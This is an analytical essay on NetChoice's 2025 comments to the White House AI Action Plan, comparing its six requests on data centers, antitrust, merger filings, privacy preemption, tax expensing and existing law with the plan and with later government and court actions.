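# NetChoice's 2025 comments on the White House AI Action Plan

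## NetChoice and the government's request for comments

On 14 March 2025 NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies, sent the White House ten pages of advice on artificial intelligence. The Trump administration was writing a national strategy for AI and had invited suggestions from the public. NetChoice made six requests, on subjects from data centers to taxes, and argued throughout for light regulation. On 23 July the White House published the strategy as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Comparing NetChoice's requests with the plan, and with what the government did outside it, gives some idea of how much an industry group gains from submitting comments. Puzzlingly, NetChoice asked the federal government to override state privacy laws but not state AI laws, though by June it was publicly demanding that state AI laws be overridden too.

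### The association

NetChoice began work in Washington in March 2001, backed by online businesses that, according to its *About Us* page, faced barriers to e-commerce. Its early fights were over internet sales taxes, wine shipments across state lines and online real-estate brokerage. It later took up content moderation, children's use of social media and the tax treatment of data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems.

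NetChoice's members range from Google, Meta, Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Airbnb to much smaller firms such as Swimply, a marketplace for renting private swimming pools, according to a declaration by its general counsel in one of its suits against California (Cleland, 2026). A roster from January 2026 includes OpenAI, X, Waymo and JPMorgan Chase. It is less clear whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a member. The roster omits xAI, but it also omits Google, so it is an imperfect guide. NetChoice did not call xAI a member when it applauded the company's lawsuit against Colorado. TikTok joined in 2019 but was no longer a member by May 2024. Two people told Politico that the office of Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had pressed NetChoice to drop it.

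In a footnote to *Comment for the Record*, NetChoice's director of policy, Hedger (2025), wrote that the views in it do not necessarily represent those of NetChoice's members. Hedger also told the White House that several members would file their own comments. The members' interests are still easy to find in the text. Hedger presented the antitrust troubles of five companies, including members Google, Meta and Amazon, as a drag on American AI.

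Contributions have made up more than 92% of the association's revenue every year since 2017, and practically all of it since 2020, according to ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a profile compiled from tax filings. The profile shows how fast the budget grew, but it doesn't break down the contributions by contributor, so it doesn't show how much Google or Meta pays. The figures for 2024 come from Siviq, another database of nonprofit filings.

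| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 2020 | $3.2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2021 | $14.6 million | $12.7 million |
| 2022 | $34.1 million | $31.6 million |
| 2023 | $15.3 million | $13.2 million |
| 2024 | $22.6 million | $21.5 million |

The jump came in 2021, the year NetChoice sued Florida and Texas over laws that restricted how social networks moderate posts. Legal bills probably explain it, though the summary data do not itemize them. Salaries do not explain it, since pay for executives and staff came to about $2 million out of $31.6 million in 2022.

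NetChoice gives some of the money to other advocacy groups. *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, by Issue One, a nonprofit critical of the tech industry's political influence, describes two such grants. In 2024 NetChoice gave $580,000 to Patriot Voices, a group that former senator Rick Santorum and his wife founded and that has opposed the Kids Online Safety Act. The grant was more than three quarters of what Patriot Voices raised that year. In 2023 NetChoice provided all of the $210,000 that the Stop Child Predators Coalition received.

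NetChoice, by contrast, spends little on federal lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts its spending at $60,000 for April through June 2026. In the same quarter, TechNet, a rival trade association, spent $440,000, Alphabet (Google's parent) spent $5.3 million, and Meta spent nearly $6 million, about a hundred times as much as NetChoice. NetChoice's big members evidently do their own lobbying in Washington. They were pressing the same officials with far more money, which makes it harder to credit NetChoice with changing federal policy.

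NetChoice sues states on a large scale, and set up a litigation center for this purpose in March 2023. LexisNexis' *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States* (2024) called NetChoice "the chief litigator for the industry" and counted ten lawsuits against new state laws, mostly on social media and children's safety online, with temporary injunctions in nine. The caseload has since grown. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced a new suit on 13 November 2026, and the menu on that NetChoice web page lists 27 cases against 18 states and the city of Chicago. The New York suit is typical. The state wants social media platforms to display warning labels about addictive features, and NetChoice argues that this violates the First Amendment, according to Mion (2026) in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law*.

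NetChoice's 2024 winning streak has ended. In July of that year, the Supreme Court sent NetChoice's best-known case, *Moody v. NetChoice*, back to the lower courts because neither appeals court had properly analyzed the Florida and Texas disputes. In February 2026, a federal judge in Virginia ruled for NetChoice against a law limiting under-16s to an hour a day on social media. But the Ninth Circuit had upheld most of a California law on personalized feeds in September 2025, and in October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit held that Florida's restrictions on minors' accounts survive First Amendment review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that opposes NetChoice in these disputes, predicts more defeats. EPIC says in *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* that the newest suits repeat arguments courts have already rejected.

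NetChoice spends most of its effort fighting state laws one at a time, so it has an obvious reason to want a single federal law in their place.

### The request for information

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Section 4 of the order (Federal Register, 2025) gave his advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days, until 22 July, to produce an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

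The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then sought public comments through a request for information, a formal notice that a US agency uses to invite comments before it settles a policy. The notice went out through the National Science Foundation, whose coordinating office for federal computing research, NITRD, collected the replies. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 6 February 2025 (90 Fed. Reg. 9088).

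The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) was open to anyone, including companies, academics, state and tribal governments, and private citizens. Each person or institution could submit one response of up to 15 pages by 11:59 p.m. on 15 March. OSTP suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, data privacy, competition, export controls and "regulation and governance". Neither taxes nor state law was on the list, but commenters were expressly free to raise other topics. NetChoice filed on Friday, 14 March, the day before the deadline.

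*Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, gave an early count of 8,755 comments before the government had published any of them. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068, even after the office removed duplicates and replies that did not address the request.

A comment of this kind has very little legal weight. An agency proposing a binding regulation normally has to answer significant objections, and a court can strike the regulation down if the agency ignores them. A request for information creates no such duty. The National Science Foundation promised only that comments would be "taken into consideration". It also required every commenter to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution", which appears on the last page of Hedger's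 submission. Officials could therefore have copied a paragraph from NetChoice into the plan, or left the submission unread, without having to tell anyone. This makes the submission's influence hard to establish. Where the plan matches it, officials may have borrowed from NetChoice, but they may also have already held the same view or read it in one of the other ten thousand comments.

### Preemption, and who can do it

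Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. For example, California and Virginia define personal data differently, so an online shop with customers in both states has to work out which of its records count under each law and treat them accordingly. If Congress passed a national privacy law with a preemption clause, the shop would follow the federal definition everywhere. Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states demand more, which is roughly what businesses that complain of a "patchwork" of state rules want to avoid.

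Mintz reported at the time that several technology companies used the request for information to ask for preemption of state AI laws. One AI company wanted relief from the 781 AI bills that it said state legislators had introduced that year. A group of state legislators took the opposite view and urged the administration to consult them, arguing that the federal government could learn from the expertise the states had built up. Preemption was therefore already under discussion in March 2025, and NetChoice had the opportunity to raise it but did not.

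Whether the federal government can grant such a request depends on whether it acts by statute, regulation or executive order. A statute passed by Congress binds companies and citizens as well as the government, and it can preempt state law. A regulation can do the same if Congress has given the agency authority to issue it. With an executive order, the president can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, but he cannot cancel a state's law or rewrite the tax code unless a statute gives him that authority. Under the usual limits in Section 6 of Executive Order 14179, officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and within the money available, and nobody can sue to enforce it. The next president can also revoke an order without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's.

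A White House plan ranks below all of these. It lists what the administration thinks the government should do, and an item on it changes nothing until someone follows up with an order, a regulation, a grant condition or a bill.

### The plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 runs to 23 pages and contains more than 90 recommended actions, most of them addressed to federal agencies. Its authors were Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan has three "pillars", summarized under 30 headings. The first and longest, on innovation, covers deregulation, open-source models, research and the government's own use of AI, and proposes steering federal funds away from states with burdensome AI rules. The second, on infrastructure,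 covers permits for data centers, the electric grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third covers exports of American AI, controls on chip sales to rivals, and security risks from the most advanced models.

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan was published, on data center permits, AI exports and alleged ideological bias in AI systems that the government buys. Other items took longer. The plan called for OSTP to ask the public which existing federal rules hold AI back. OSTP did so two months later, on 26 September, in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opened a second round of public comments.

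Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that the plan "reflects and incorporates many of the policy recommendations" in the public comments, but they did not trace any passage to a particular commenter. They also noticed a large gap in the plan, which does not mention immigration even though many respondents, including Google, had stressed its importance for keeping AI talent in the United States. The analysts were not very surprised, since high-skilled immigration divides the president's supporters.

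## The six requests in the submission

Hedger began with China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an AI model that rivaled leading American ones, and Trump had called it a "wakeup call" for American industry. Hedger agreed, writing that China had rapidly closed the gap, regardless of how DeepSeek had built the model, and that America's lead was "tenuous". But he argued that the country needed only some changes "at the margins", not a "radical new approach", because its traditional approach to technology had already produced Google, Amazon, Meta and X.

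He described that approach with the phrases "permissionless innovation" and "regulatory humility". Under permissionless innovation, companies may try out new technologies and business models by default. Government stops them in advance only if there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and otherwise deals with problems as they come up. Hedger took this definition from a 2016 checklist by Adam Thierer and Michael Wilt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Regulatory humility means that regulators should not try to foresee every misuse of a technology and should answer actual problems with narrow rules for particular sectors. Hedger gave the example of the Ford Model T, writing that if today's car regulations had applied to it, the car industry as we know it would probably not exist.

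The Model T comparison is an argument about timing. Governments eventually regulated cars heavily, and Hedger did not suggest they were wrong to. Waiting worked fairly well for cars because each accident did limited harm and lawmakers could learn from it. People who want earlier rules for AI doubt that its worst harms would be like that, and Hedger did not address this concern.

He also wrote that investors need stable policy, which is in some tension with his first three requests, since in each he asks Trump to reverse something done under Biden. Hedger would presumably answer that Biden's changes had made policy unstable. He listed these three requests as "immediate actions" for the administration, and the other three as things for it to support, partly by working with Congress.

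### Data centers on federal land

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), told the secretaries of defense and energy to each look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for data centers capable of developing the most advanced AI models. Biden wanted the permits finished by the end of 2025 and the data centers running by the end of 2027.

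Hedger liked the order's faster permits and use of federal land. He objected to its conditions, which he called "unrelated policy objectives": prevailing wages (in his view a favor to unions), clean energy, climate and environmental studies, and chip-buying quotas that domestic suppliers probably could not meet soon. He compared the order to Biden's programs for broadband and electric-car chargers, which had achieved little despite budgets in the tens of billions of dollars.

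The energy condition, at least, seems related to data centers. They use huge amounts of electricity, and Biden said he required new clean generation to keep them from taking clean power from other users or straining the grid. His fairly broad definition of clean energy included nuclear power and fossil fuel plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Hedger's worry about delay is still reasonable, since nobody was going to build a new nuclear reactor by the end of 2027.

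The comparison with broadband and chargers is weaker. Those programs handed out public money, whereas Biden offered federal land and expected companies to pay for the data centers and their power. A company that disliked the terms of a federal lease could also build on private land. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

### The antitrust cases

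In his second request, Hedger asked the administration to seek a settlement with Google and reexamine other antitrust cases and investigations involving large AI investors. He named Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. He argued that early AI development depends on the money, data and expertise of such companies, and that antitrust proceedings take up their executives' time and leave the companies unsure what they will be allowed to own.

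Hedger's main example was the Justice Department's case over Google's dominance in search. In November 2024 the department asked the court to bar Google from owning any stake in a rival search company or a "rival query-based AI product". Google had invested $3 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, including $1 billion announced two days after Trump's inauguration. Hedger wrote that Google would have had to "pull funding" from Anthropic.

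That overstates the effect somewhat. If Google sold its shares, Anthropic would keep the money Google had already paid for them, but it would lose a source of future funding, and a rushed sale might lower the value of its shares. The department made its proposal because chatbots may one day replace search engines, and a search monopolist that owns part of a chatbot company has less reason to want that company to succeed.

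The example was also out of date when Hedger wrote, because Trump's Justice Department had already dropped the demand, as he acknowledged. His remaining objection was to the proposed limits on "self-preferencing" (Google's favoring of its own products), which he said would keep Google from building its AI tightly into its other services. That would hurt Google, and perhaps its users, but it is much less drastic than a forced sale.

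Hedger called these "Biden's antitrust cases", which is misleading for Google. The docket number in his footnote, 1:20-cv-03010, shows that the case dates from 2020, when Trump was president. Biden's officials wrote the proposed remedies, but only after the trial judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. Settling at that stage would have meant negotiating over the penalty for a proven violation, and Hedger did not say what Google should give up in return. In a later comment to OSTP, NetChoice still complained of "outlandish antitrust cases".

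### Merger filings

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger (the 2024 threshold was $119.5 million) must file a form with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, typically 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. In 2023 the FTC proposed a much longer form, and in October 2024 adopted a pared-down version. According to GAO's *Federal Trade Commission* (2024), a review by Congress's watchdog agency, the new rule took effect on 10 February 2025, about a month before NetChoice's submission.

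Hedger's case against it starts with investors, who put money into a startup only if they see a way to take it out at a profit, either when the startup sells shares to the public or when a larger company buys it. Startups now tend to go public later, so the prospect of a buyer matters more, and anything that discourages buyers also discourages investment in AI startups. NetChoice's *Proposed Changes to HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2023), its comment on the original proposal, reported that 58% of American startup founders hope a larger company will buy their startup, while 17% hope to go public.

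The argument is plausible, but the numbers Hedger attached to it are wrong. He wrote that the changes more than quadrupled the paperwork and added an estimated $350 million in filing costs. Both figures come from NetChoice's 2023 comment and describe the proposal, which never took effect. The $350 million is the FTC's estimate (2023). "More than quadrupling" was slightly too high even for the proposal, because the FTC expected the average filing to go from 37 hours to 144, or 3.9 times as long. The FTC's *Supplemental Supporting Statement for Amendments to the Hart-Scott-Rodino Rules* (2024) gives much lower estimates for the rule it adopted.

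| | 2023 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per filing (previously 37 hours) | 144 hours | 105 hours |
| Filings per year | 7,096 (projected) | 3,515 (actual figure for 2023) |
| Assumed cost of an hour's work | $460 | $583 |
| Added cost per year | $350 million | $139.3 million |

Much of the drop in cost is unrelated to the form, because the FTC had expected about twice as many filings as it received. At the later filing count and hourly cost, the proposal would have cost about $219 million a year, so the shorter form accounts for roughly $80 million of the savings. NetChoice has since corrected its figure for the increase in hours. *Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification and Report Form* (Hedger, 2026) gives the increase as 37 hours to 105, "nearly a tripling".

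The final rule added an average of $39,644 to the cost of each filing. That is about 0.03% of the value of the smallest deal that required a filing, probably too little to deter many buyers. NetChoice has better arguments about delay, which the FTC's figures leave out. NetChoice's 2023 comment cited an asset manager's estimate that a 30-day delay in closing deals could cost companies $12 billion, and noted that only about 2% of reportable deals get a second, closer review. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in February 2026 because the FTC had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs.

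Hedger also wrongly wrote that the new requirements covered effects on labor markets. The FTC had dropped those disclosures, as Bloomberg Government's *US Antitrust Enforcers Revamp Premerger Notification Program* (2024) reported on the day of the vote. He also complained that Biden's officials had suspended "early termination", the practice of letting harmless deals close before the 30 days are up. The suspension was a real loss, as more than half of all reported deals used to get early termination, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Finalizes a Smaller Merger Tax, but a Tax Nonetheless*, which is critical of the new rule. But the FTC had announced that it would lift the suspension once the rule took effect.

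All five FTC commissioners voted for the rule, including the Republican Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chairman by the time NetChoice wrote. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the 2023 proposal a "nonstarter" and the final rule "a lawful improvement over the status quo". He noted that investment funds and limited partnerships had grown from 10% of buyers to nearly 40% in twenty years, and that the old form did not reveal enough about who was behind them. NetChoice was therefore asking Trump to undo a rule that his own FTC chairman had recently defended. Repealing a regulation also normally takes a new round of notice and public comment, so it would not have been an "immediate action".

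Hedger warned that the new form would push the United States toward a European model of months-long reviews. The European Union does ask for more information up front in difficult cases, but it has a short form for simple ones. In his 2026 comment, Hedger urged the American agencies to copy that short form.

### A national privacy law

Hedger called data, along with electricity, the fuel of AI and complained about the patchwork of state privacy laws. Nineteen states had enacted such laws by September 2024, according to the *State Data Privacy Act* (2024), a model bill from Consumer Reports and EPIC, which consider most of those laws too weak. Small firms can least afford the lawyers needed to keep track of the laws, and people's rights vary from state to state. These are real problems, but Hedger did not give an example of an AI system that a state privacy law had held back.

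To replace the state laws, NetChoice offered its own model bill, posted in 2021. As Hedger described it, the bill would apply to organizations that handle data on more than 10,000 people. Those organizations would have to tell people when sensitive data leaks, show people their data on request, delete it if asked, and let people opt out of its sale to third parties. The FTC would enforce the law against businesses and the Justice Department would enforce it against non-commercial bodies. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents.

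The bill also has a "safe harbor", which lets an organization demonstrate compliance by following approved self-regulatory guidelines. Similar provisions are common in business proposals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section by Section Summary*, for example, describes the Chamber's version, under which a company counts as compliant if it follows industry guidelines that the FTC has approved. A safe harbor gives companies certainty, especially small ones without privacy lawyers. How much it protects consumers depends on how demanding the approved guidelines are.

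Finally, a preemption clause would override state privacy laws. Hedger called this the most important part, and NetChoice's record supports this. NetChoice (2024) declined to support an earlier federal bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, partly because it left some state laws in place and let individuals sue. In a separate filing to a House working group on privacy, NetChoice again asked Congress for a single national standard without private lawsuits.

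The 10,000-person threshold could create problems for the small firms it exempts. If the preemption clause covered only organizations subject to the federal law, firms below the threshold would remain under state law. Many states exempt small businesses now, but ACT | The App Association's *A Smart Federal Privacy Law Should Start with Lessons from the States* (2025) predicts that states would soon extend their rules to any firms Congress left out. Small businesses would then be almost the only ones still subject to differing state laws. If the clause instead preempted state privacy laws for everyone, customers of the smallest firms could be left with neither state nor federal protection.

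Privacy advocates have a more basic objection. CDT (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for digital civil liberties, told the House working group that to prevent harms such as fraud and discrimination, any effective law must limit how companies collect, use and share data. The rights in NetChoice's bill mostly rely on individuals to find out what data a company holds about them and object.

Preempting state privacy laws could also remove some state rules on AI, because several of these laws cover automated decisions as well as data. Virginia's and Colorado's, for example, let residents opt out of automated profiling that feeds into important decisions about them, such as whether they get housing or insurance. A federal law that overrode these laws entirely would take away that right, even if it didn't mention automated decisions. None of the consumer rights Hedger listed from NetChoice's bill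 would replace it.

How much state law a federal privacy law would preempt depends on its wording. The American Privacy Rights Act would have preempted state provisions "covered by" its own, with listed exceptions, according to the *American Privacy Rights Act Cheat Sheet*. Under a clause like that, a state rule on automated decisions has a good chance of surviving if the federal law doesn't address the subject. But a draft privacy bill from the Senate Commerce Committee has one section on civil rights and algorithms and another on opting out of "consequential" decisions, and these could have displaced state rules on the same subjects. Even the broadest privacy clause would probably not preempt laws written specifically for AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by high-risk systems.

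### Taxes

The fifth request was for full expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment from its taxable income in the first year. Without it, the company deducts the same total over several years, and a deduction now is worth more than the same deduction later. Hedger argued that AI companies would benefit especially, because they have to keep buying new servers and building data centers to house them.

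Hedger wrote that the 2017 tax law had allowed 100% expensing until the end of 2022 and that the provision had "now expired". The date is right, but the share of the cost that a company could deduct at once was falling by 20 percentage points a year, and in March 2025 it was still 40%. On $100 million of servers, a company with enough taxable profit would have saved about $11 million in tax in the first year, including the ordinary deduction on the rest, compared with $21 million under full expensing. Hedger also exaggerated when he compared full expensing with deductions spread over "decades". Companies write off servers over about five years. Data center buildings do take decades, but they generally did not qualify for the 2017 provision.

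NetChoice confuses two tax breaks in its passage on research. In the heading, it asks for full expensing of research and development (R&D), which is a deduction, but in the text it asks for "restoring" the R&D tax credit, which is subtracted directly from the tax a company owes. Congress had made the credit permanent in 2015, so it did not need restoring. Companies had instead lost the immediate deduction. Since 2022, they had been required to spread the cost of domestic research over five years, so a firm that spent $10 million on engineers' salaries could deduct only $1 million in the first year. NetChoice almost certainly wanted this rule changed, as the heading suggests.

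Hedger's reason for subsidizing research, which applies to either tax break, is that other firms learn from a company's discoveries without paying for them, so without a subsidy companies do less research than would be good for the economy. He did not estimate what the tax changes would cost the government.

### Existing law

Hedger's last request was that the government enforce existing laws. He called the idea that AI is an unregulated "wild west" a fiction meant to justify more government control. He wrote that health privacy law and the Food and Drug Administration's rules already apply to AI in medicine, and that credit laws apply to AI in lending. Civil rights law forbids discrimination in hiring and housing whether a person or a program makes the decision, and the FTC can punish companies for deceptive claims about their AI. He approvingly quoted a bipartisan House task force, which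 had recommended in December 2024 that existing agencies handle AI within their own fields.

As further reassurance, he wrote that current AI systems can detect deepfake audio 99% of the time. His footnote cites a news article headlined "Pindrop claims to detect AI audio deepfakes with 99% accuracy". Pindrop sells deepfake detection, so the figure is a vendor's claim about its own product and does not show that detectors in general perform this well.

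Existing law covers a lot, but the sectoral approach leaves gaps between sectors. Lee (2022), testifying to Congress for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said that federal safeguards protect personal data in areas such as credit, finance and health care, while equally sensitive commercial data elsewhere is largely unregulated. For instance, federal health privacy law protects what someone tells a doctor about their symptoms, but generally not the same description typed into a consumer chatbot. Hedger himself made a similar argument when he asked for a national privacy law.

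Some of the laws on his list also do less than he suggested. He wrote that prosecutors can pursue election deepfakes because federal law bans misinformation that prevents people from voting. That would cover a fake recording that gives the wrong election date, but probably not one that shows a candidate confessing to a crime. Discrimination law applies to hiring software, but a rejected applicant usually can't see how the software treated other applicants, and so may never suspect a violation. Most of these laws also apply after the harm has occurred, and none of the laws Hedger listed requires a developer to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

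NetChoice wants lawmakers to find specific gaps in existing law and fill only those. Hedger conceded that some uses of AI "may require targeted regulatory updates", but warned that broad new AI laws would often duplicate existing ones, adding costs without protecting anyone better. I think few supporters of regulation would object to this in principle, but they would disagree about how many gaps there are and whether to fill them before someone gets hurt. It is hard to tell where NetChoice stands on those questions, because privacy is the only gap Hedger named.

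NetChoice did not ask for preemption of state AI laws in the submission or in its online summary. Hedger argued that new AI rules were unnecessary partly because state consumer protection and civil rights laws already apply to AI.

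## How the requests compare with the plan and with later government action

The table below shows how closely the plan matches each request. A request is "matched" if the plan recommends substantially what NetChoice asked for, "partly matched" if the plan recommends some of it or a weaker step in the same direction, and "absent" if the plan doesn't address it. These grades are based only on the plan's text. The last two columns show what the president, Congress, the agencies and the courts did separately.

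| Request | In the plan | Action elsewhere | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Executive Order 14141 | Partly matched: federal land and faster permits, but no mention of the order | Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 | Granted |
| Settle or reexamine antitrust cases | Partly matched: a review of FTC investigations and orders | Trump's officials kept litigating, with mixed results | Google search and Meta rulings appealed in early 2026; Amazon trial set for February 2027 |
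| Undo the HSR changes | Absent | A federal judge struck down the new form in February 2026 | Old form back in use; agencies considering a new one |
| National privacy law | Absent | None | Not enacted |
| Full expensing | Absent | Congress restored it in July 2025 | Granted for equipment and domestic research |
| Enforce existing law | Partly matched: agencies apply existing law, but the emphasis is on repealing rules | New federal law on sexual deepfakes; FTC dropped one AI order | No broad federal AI law |

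None of NetChoice's six requests receives the top grade. But the government granted two of them almost completely through actions outside the plan, and a court granted most of another, so the plan is a poor measure of what NetChoice got.

### Data centers

The plan's infrastructure chapter starts with the same complaint as Hedger's. According to the White House, environmental permitting and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build data centers and power plants as fast as AI requires. The plan recommended that agencies with large landholdings look for suitable sites. It also called for exempting routine data center work from full environmental review, opening the FAST-41 fast-track permitting program to more projects, and considering a nationwide permit for construction that affects wetlands and streams.

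The plan does not mention Order 14141, but Trump revoked it the day the plan was released, in a one-sentence section of his own data center order. The new order directs the departments of the interior and energy to offer sites on federal land, and the defense secretary to lease land on military bases. It has none of the wage or clean-energy conditions that Hedger disliked and is, at least formally, the "rescind and replace" he asked for.

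The replacement order also includes measures Hedger did not request. It directs the commerce secretary to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, for large projects, such as those with at least $500 million in committed investment. Hedger had cited Biden's broadband and car-charger subsidies as a warning, though his complaint was about the red tape attached to them. The order also favors certain kinds of energy. Power equipment can qualify for support if it serves gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal or other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that can run steadily or on demand, but the order does not list wind or solar. Hedger had asked for flexibility, but Trump partly replaced Biden's energy preferences with his own.

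The plan's position on chips may be closer to Biden's than Hedger wanted. He had complained about quotas that domestic suppliers could not meet. The plan sets no quota, but it says the American AI computing stack should be "built on American products".

Speeding up permits takes much longer than revoking an order, which requires only a signature. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* (2025), by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, warned that many parts of the order would require changes to existing regulations, a slow process likely to attract lawsuits. Finding land was quicker. The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, and chose four of them the day after the plan came out. Biden's conditions evidently had not stopped the search for sites, although they might have deterred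 developers later.

### The antitrust cases

The plan recommends reviewing all FTC investigations begun under Biden to make sure they do not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommends reviewing the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seeking to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation.

This passage sounds much like Hedger's request that the administration "reexamine" Biden-era cases and investigations, but it covers very little of what worried him. It leaves out the Justice Department, which brought the suits against Google and Apple. The FTC's suits against Meta and Amazon were already in court, so they were no longer investigations, and they had not yet produced final orders. The Meta suit also dates from December 2020, before Biden took office. Of the five companies Hedger named, only Microsoft clearly fits the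 wording, because the FTC opened a broad investigation of it in late 2024. The passage does not mention settlements either.

Trump's officials went on fighting the big cases:

- **Google search.** The Justice Department still wanted the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, a demand Hedger left out of his submission. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused. He did bar Google from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and the department cross-appealed in February.
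- **Google advertising.** In April 2025 a judge in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for advertising technology. The department then asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange. She heard closing arguments in November 2025.
- **Meta.** The FTC took Meta to trial in April 2025, a month after NetChoice's submission, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November, when the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, and appealed in January 2026.
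- **Amazon.** The FTC's antitrust suit is set for trial in February 2027. Amazon did settle a separate FTC case in September 2025, over how it enrolled people in Prime, but that was a consumer-protection case and cost it $2.5 billion.
- **Apple.** A judge refused to dismiss the Justice Department's suit in June 2025.

NetChoice wanted the administration to intervene less, but what relief its members got came mostly from judges. Hedger (2025), in *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that the agencies had "continued many Biden-era antitrust cases". He was happier with Judge Mehta, who had written in the Google search case that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". Hedger took this to mean that antitrust cases begun years ago rest on obsolete ideas of the market. That is a fair reading of why Mehta rejected the harshest remedies.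 But Mehta also extended his ban on exclusive deals to Gemini, so he evidently thought Google might try to dominate AI as it had dominated search.

The White House could not easily blame the FTC's independence for the lack of settlements. The Justice Department has always answered to the president. The Supreme Court has now left the FTC "as beholden to the White House" as the department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

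### Merger filings

The plan does not mention the HSR rules, though it gives the FTC instructions on other matters. NetChoice got what it wanted on the new form through a lawsuit brought by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, even though Trump's FTC defended the form. Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* (2026) recounts that the Chamber sued in January 2025, two months before Hedger wrote.

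On 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas sided with the Chamber. The FTC may demand only information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger is illegal, and the judge found that it had not shown the new form met that standard (National Law Review, *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit briefly put the ruling on hold, then let it take effect on 19 March, which allowed companies to return to the old form immediately. The FTC said it would still accept the new, longer form (Holland & Knight, 2026), perhaps to spare companies that had already filled it in.

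The victory may not last. Within a week, the FTC and the Justice Department were asking the public for ideas for another form and calling the old one "insufficient", according to Koenig's *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking* (2026). In May the FTC got the court to pause its appeal until the end of 2026 while it considered a replacement. *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review* (2026), by Paul Weiss, a law firm that advises on mergers, reported that the agencies hoped to publish any proposal by then. The firm expected them to ask for less information about harmless deals, but also to cover more deals and collect more detailed information. NetChoice would welcome the lighter requirements for harmless deals but not the other changes.

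Hedger had also objected to the December 2023 merger guidelines, which explain how the FTC and the Justice Department decide whether a deal threatens competition. The guidelines are not binding law, but companies planning a merger read them closely. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, kept them in February 2025, before NetChoice's submission, and the Justice Department did the same. Ferguson argued that the guidelines should not change with every new president, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. The law firm found his decision somewhat surprising, since only Democrats had voted for the guidelines at the FTC. Ferguson's reasoning resembles Hedger's argument that investors need stable policy, but Ferguson concluded that the guidelines should stay.

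In January 2026, FTC lawyer Michael Franchak said the merger guidelines helped the agency assess AI mergers because the field is so volatile (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

NetChoice did better on the speed of merger reviews. The agencies again let harmless deals close early, as the FTC had promised before Trump took office, and stopped sending companies letters warning that a deal might still be challenged after the waiting period. In mid-2026 the Justice Department added an option for narrower document demands in its closer reviews, along with a model timetable. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* saw this as a business-friendly break with the Biden years.

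### Taxes and privacy

Full expensing is missing from the plan, most likely because Congress had already restored it. Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025, 19 days before the plan came out. The law lets companies deduct in the first year the whole cost of equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. Unlike the 2017 provision, this deduction has no end date. It nearly doubles the first-year tax saving on servers compared with the rules in force when Hedger wrote.

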